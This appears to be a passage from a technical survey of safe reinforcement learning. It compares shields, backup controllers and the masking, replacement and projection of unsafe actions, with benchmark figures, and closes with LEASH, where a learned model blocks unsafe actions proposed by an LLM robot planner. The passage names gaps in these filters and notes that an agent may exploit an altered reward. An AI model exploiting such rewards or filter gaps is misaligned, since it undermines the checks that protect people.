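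The most relevant test used a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second as it drove round three tyres to a goal. Collisions at higher speeds counted more heavily against the safety budget. Starting from a baseline trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the budget after every update in all five runs. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a baseline trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again stayed within the budget. Unlike the Fetch robot in Chow and colleagues' trial, the car was learning while it drove, so this is direct evidence of safe exploration on a physical machine, though a small one on a closed track.

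One comparison tested the value of a baseline trained on a similar task. A simulated robot had to find a goal half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on. SOOPER, with this baseline in reserve, learned faster than SAILR, a method whose backup only braked, and both stayed within the limit. The two methods differ in other ways, so the backup may explain only part of the gap. When SOOPER kept the baseline in reserve but trained its new policy from scratch, it did not succeed within 200 episodes, so much of the benefit came from starting with a competent policy.

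### How a weak backup limits the learner

The learner can visit only states from which the backup controller could return it to safety. Bastani demonstrated the extreme case by removing the cart's recovery policy, leaving only the controller that balances the pole. The shield then had to keep the cart within that controller's small certified region, so the cart was perfectly safe but hardly moved.

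Goodall and Belardinelli found the same with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and for hopping forward. Their backup could only hold the robot near a standing position. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the robot stood still and earned 1,000 points for staying upright. In a table of results, this would look like perfect safety with a good score, even though the learner never chose an action.

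In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, the shape of the Lyapunov function causes a similar loss. The certified region has to be a complete level set, so if one grid state fails, the region can't grow in any direction. If the true safe region is long and narrow and the level sets are round, the method can't reach most of the safe region.

A learner that can update its knowledge depends less on its starting point. Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three baselines with different levels of caution, and it reached about the same final performance from each. Progress is much slower under the conditions that proofs require. The method of As and colleagues may add a new policy to its safe collection only if the policy is close enough to one already there. With 100 steps per episode, an unused budget of 5, and typical values of 0.1 for the disturbances and 1 for the other constants, the two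 policies' actions may differ by only about 0.00005 on average. This limit depends on the square of the episode length, as does Chow and colleagues' optimality condition.

### Checking the backup itself

None of these methods can prove that its controller is safe without prior assumptions or information. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that model predictive shielding and its variants need a description of the safe states before they can plan a way back to them. Berkenkamp and colleagues derive their first policy from the approximate model, which they assume is accurate near the goal. Wendl and colleagues train theirs in simulators with varied dynamics and penalise actions whose results differ between simulators. This works if the real machine behaves like one of the simulators.

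A controller's good record in ordinary use is limited evidence that it can take over safely from a learner. The record covers only the states that the controller reaches by itself, whereas a learner will hand over control in unfamiliar ones, such as at high speed or halfway through a turn. A shield that simulates each handover can catch some of these cases, but only if its model is also accurate in those states.

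The designer can also let the agent learn its own backup. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy, and the shield uses the current estimate of where that backup is safe. The designer then doesn't need to supply a controller, but both the backup and the estimate are unreliable early in training.

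## Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions compared

Shields, barrier filters and backup controllers all test an action before the machine carries it out, but they respond differently when an action fails the test. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 such methods, sorts them into three types by this response, and compares the types on the same tasks. The safety function in the comparison labels each action in each state as verified safe or not. It may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an action that could lead to harm.

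- Masking gives the agent only safe actions to choose from, like Alshiekh and colleagues' preemptive shield.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute can be a random safe action or, as in Bastani's shield, the action of a backup controller.
- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, like Dalal and colleagues' correction layer.

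With a short list of actions, a mask is a true or false value for each action. Pranger and Könighofer's library supplies a mask at every step. The agent rescales the probabilities of the actions that remain. For example, if its probabilities are 0.5 for left, 0.3 for straight on and 0.2 for right, and left is unsafe, they become 0.6 for straight on and 0.4 for right.

The differences are clearer with continuous actions. Suppose a motor accepts torques from −10 to 10, only those from −4 to 4 are safe, and the agent proposes 5. Projection changes this to 4, and random replacement picks a random torque from the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking shrinks the agent's whole range to fit the safe one, so 5 becomes 2, and even a safe proposal of 3 becomes 1.2. The agent can then reach every safe torque only if the two ranges have the same centre. If the safe torques ran from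 −8 to 2, the agent could use only those from −2 to 2, which is 40% of the safe range.

The three types also lead to different exploration. If an untrained agent proposed torques evenly from −10 to 10, projection would apply exactly −4 or 4, the limits of the safe range, on 60% of steps. Random replacement and masking would spread the torques evenly over that range.

### The drone and pendulum benchmark

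Krasowski and colleagues used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a drone hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables and two controls. They computed a safe set for each task in advance, and every method used that set.

They trained agents with DQN, TD3, SAC, and both continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO, using ten random seeds for each configuration. TD3 and SAC choose continuous actions and, like DDPG, can reuse experience from earlier policies.

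Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions all prevented every safety violation, as the theory predicts, so the three methods differ only in how much reward the agent earns and how often the safeguard has to intervene. Without a safeguard, the drone policies from TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96% in tests after training.

The table compares random replacement with projection on the drone task. Scores closer to zero are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations over 30 test episodes.

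| Algorithm | Score with replacement | Score with projection | Actions replaced | Actions projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 ± 0.06 | −0.31 ± 0.10 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 ± 0.16 | −0.34 ± 0.14 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 ± 0.04 | −0.25 ± 0.05 | 12% | 26% |
| DQN | −0.05 ± 0.01 | −0.09 ± 0.06 | 0% | 12% |
| SAC | −0.15 ± 0.01 | −0.20 ± 0.01 | 5% | 52% |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average. The difference in score is clear only for SAC, where it is five times the standard deviation. For the other algorithms the ranges overlap, and projection scored higher with continuous PPO. The difference in interventions is more convincing, because replacement changed fewer actions with all five algorithms.

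Replacement's advantage in score also depends on choosing the substitute action at random. When a backup controller chose the action instead, the average score over the five algorithms was −0.23, almost the same as projection's −0.24 and worse than random replacement's −0.18.

On the drone, masking scored −0.16 ± 0.03 with TD3, about as well as replacement, but only −0.43 ± 0.09 with continuous PPO. On the pendulum, nearly every configuration of every method scored between −0.06 and −0.15, so the methods differed little on that task.

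Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection intervenes often because a projected action usually takes the system towards the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent has very little choice left. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller to build it from.

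Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe point, so their results provide little evidence about tasks where the agent could get more reward by going close to a limit.

### Which action gets the credit

As with the water tank's correcting shield, the designer has to decide what the agent learns from a corrected action. Most learning algorithms assume that the action the agent chose produced the reward, but replacement and projection break this assumption.

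Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase can go forward or stop. Going forward would send it down the stairs, so the filter replaces "forward" with "stop", which earns a reward of 1. Elsewhere in the building, going forward has earned 5, and the agent's network initially predicts 5 here too. The table shows the estimates after the agent has proposed both actions many times.

| Action that receives the credit | Estimate for "forward" | Estimate for "stop" | What the agent proposes |
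|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen action | 1 | 1 | Either |
| The executed action | 5 | 1 | Forward |
| The chosen action, with a penalty of 2 for each correction | −1 | 1 | Stop |

Crediting the chosen action gives estimates that are accurate for a robot with a filter, but the agent has no reason to prefer stopping. If the executed action is credited instead, "forward" is never recorded, so nothing corrects its initial estimate of 5. The agent would have learned to stop if that estimate had started at 0. The penalty gives the two actions different values, so the agent learns to stop regardless of the initial estimate. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a fourth option, which records both the executed action and the penalised choice. In this example it gives the same estimates as the penalty.

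In the benchmark, PPO did clearly worse when the executed action got the credit instead of the chosen one. With random replacement on the drone, the filter still changed more than 80% of actions after training. When the chosen action got the credit, it changed 23% for continuous PPO and 2% for discrete PPO. With projection on the pendulum, crediting the executed action lowered continuous PPO's score from −0.06 ± 0.07 to −1.14 ± 0.42. Krasowski and colleagues explain that PPO assumes its data come from its current policy, and the filter's actions do not. SAC and TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, and their scores with replacement hardly changed.

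Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues' 2025 review of shields recommends crediting the reward to the executed action, but the benchmark supports this only for algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions.

The penalty gave the best results on average, but most of the gains in score were small. Averaged over the five algorithms, the drone score improved from −0.18 to −0.16 with replacement and from −0.24 to −0.21 with projection, which is within the spread for most of the algorithms. The penalty sometimes had a much larger effect on interventions. With discrete PPO and projection, it cut the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2%. Krasowski and colleagues used a simple constant penalty and warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that the agent may exploit the altered reward.

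### Removing the filter after training

The staircase example also shows why a policy can fail without its filter. An agent that rates "forward" and "stop" equally may choose either, which does no harm while the filter is on. With the filter off, the first "forward" sends the robot down the stairs. Even a less serious mistake could take a robot into states that the filter had always kept it out of, where its policy has had no training.

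Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their filter predicted 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept a safe path available. During training, the agent lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The table gives the return, out of a possible 250, for four weights of this penalty.

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
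|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

With the filter on, the differences between the first three weights were well within the spread, so a designer who looked only at those results might choose a weight of 1. That policy lost about 85% of its return when the filter was removed. A weight of 10 preserved the average return, though results varied much more between flights. Larger penalties led to fewer violations, but without the filter every policy still broke the drone's safety limits, including those with good returns and those trained with the largest penalties.

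By contrast, agents trained without a filter did worse when one was added, with their average return falling from 222.1 to 200.2. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so an agent could follow it closely only by breaking the limits.

Training with the filter took about five times as long per step, but the agent needed far fewer steps. The share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 82.8% to 0.22%. Some violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution. They then took policies trained in simulation and tested them on a real drone, which flew a simpler path with the filter on. A policy trained with the filter scored up to 316.1 ± 1.4, compared with 263.5 ± 7.7 for one trained without it. An agent trained without the filter but penalised for violations scored 311.7 ± 4.4, so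 a penalty achieved most of the gain on this simpler path.

In the game Snake, a penalty for each blocked action likewise only partly removed the dependence on the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes withdrawing the shield gradually, by applying it with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent increasingly experiences the results of its own mistakes. If the agent still proposes an unsafe action on one step in ten and the shield is active 90% of the time, the agent will carry out an unsafe action about once in 100 steps. The paper suggests this method for cases where the shield is too cautious and a breach is unfortunate but not dangerous.

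### Whether a permanent filter costs reward

A designer who keeps the filter on for good avoids this problem but may worry that the filter limits what the agent can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* calls this a misconception. Its theorem applies to a perfect filter, one that changes only actions that could leave the largest possible safe set, and the argument has three steps:

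1. A policy that always stays in the safe set passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it.
2. Any other policy, however reckless, behaves like some safe policy once the filter has corrected its actions.
3. The highest return available with the filter is therefore exactly the highest return of any safe policy.

An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter, and it needs no information about the filter to do so. The same is true of Alshiekh and colleagues' shields. The result doesn't cover how long learning takes. It also compares the agent only with other safe policies, so if breaking the rules would bring more reward, the agent will still get less with a filter than without one.

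The paper tests the idea on a simulated car that drives to a goal among pillars or follows a circle inside a square of walls. One version of the filter simulates each proposed action and checks whether a fallback policy could then bring the car to a safe stop. Over five seeds on each task, this version allowed no violations during training, and the agent earned at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC. On the circle task it earned more and learned faster. A second version, which relies on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimisation. The fallback policy for both versions was trained earlier in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

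Even if the theorem is correct, real filters are not perfect. As with the water tank's shield, a cautious model can permanently rule out safe actions that would earn more reward. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a car whose safety function is so cautious that the car never leaves the side of the road.

The theorem has other conditions that several methods in the earlier sections do not meet. It assumes the filter stays fixed during training, but Brorholt and colleagues' shield changes as the agent collects data. It also requires the probability of harm to be exactly zero, so it may not apply to the delivery robot on the wet floor beside the stairwell. If the designer accepts a small risk instead, Heck and colleagues show that an ordinary shield cannot always enforce the limit without also blocking some safe policies.

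Another objection is that projection can keep the agent from finding the best safe policy, even when the filter allows that policy. This can happen because projection turns different proposals into the same action, which is called action aliasing. Suppose the safe range is again −4 to 4, the best torque is 3, and the agent currently proposes 7. Algorithms such as TD3 improve an action by estimating how a small change to it would affect future reward. But the filter turns 6.9, 7 and 7.1 into 4, so the agent gets no signal to move towards 3.

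The same difficulty appears if the designer treats the projection as part of the policy and calculates how its output depends on the agent's proposed action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, prove that policy gradient methods then need a correction, because the usual gradient estimate is biased. The corrected gradient keeps only the changes that the projection does not cancel. If a ball is pressed against a wall, the agent can still learn to move it better along the wall, but gets no signal about how hard to push it against the wall.

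Markgraf and colleagues show that the problem lies in learning, not in what the filter allows. They prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. The training updates are also identical for algorithms with stochastic policies that judge actions by how much better they turn out than the state's average value. The updates differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3. If the projection is part of the environment, the agent has to learn from data that all torques above 4 have the same result. Errors in its network may leave a slight slope there, which can help by chance. If the projection is part of the policy, the gradient in that direction is exactly zero.

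The usual remedy, a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, restores the missing signal. If the agent proposes 7, the correction is 3, and a lower proposal reduces the penalty. Once the agent proposes 4 or less, the penalty disappears and the ordinary reward guides it towards 3. This works directly when the projection is part of the environment. When the projection is inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second network to estimate future penalties. In their experiments, projection inside the policy could match or outperform the other approach once it had a suitable remedy.

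Krasowski and colleagues' drone results appear to include a case of this loss. Discrete PPO without a safeguard scored −0.11 ± 0.03 and had no violations in the final tests. The safeguards presumably allowed that policy or one very like it, yet discrete PPO scored only −0.34 ± 0.14 with projection and −0.25 ± 0.14 with masking. Adding the penalty improved projection's score to −0.24 ± 0.13. However, the agent without a safeguard did have violations during training, which a real drone might not survive.

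### When nobody can write the safety function

All three types need a function that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and for many household tasks nobody can write one. A motion planner can guarantee that a robot arm hits nothing, but the arm may still lower a phone into a bowl of water. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to assess safety instead. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, plans the robot's actions. A faster model receives the camera images and scores the safety of the task, each proposed action, and each release or pouring movement. If an action scores too low, the software blocks it and the planner has to propose another. On 92 simulated tasks with three runs each, this reduced harmful runs with GPT-6 Astra from 11.2% to zero. Safe successes, which include refusing a harmful request, rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. With the weaker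 GPT-6 Luna, harmful runs fell from 61.2% to 12.7%, and safe successes rose from 23.2% to 51.1%. On a real arm, four of the five planners caused no harm in 13 runs each, but with so few runs the true rate of harm could still be about 20%. In simulation, the checks added less than 2% to the average running time with the two strongest OpenAI planners. The checks don't guarantee safety, because the scoring model can be wrong, and during a long movement it checks only releases and pouring.
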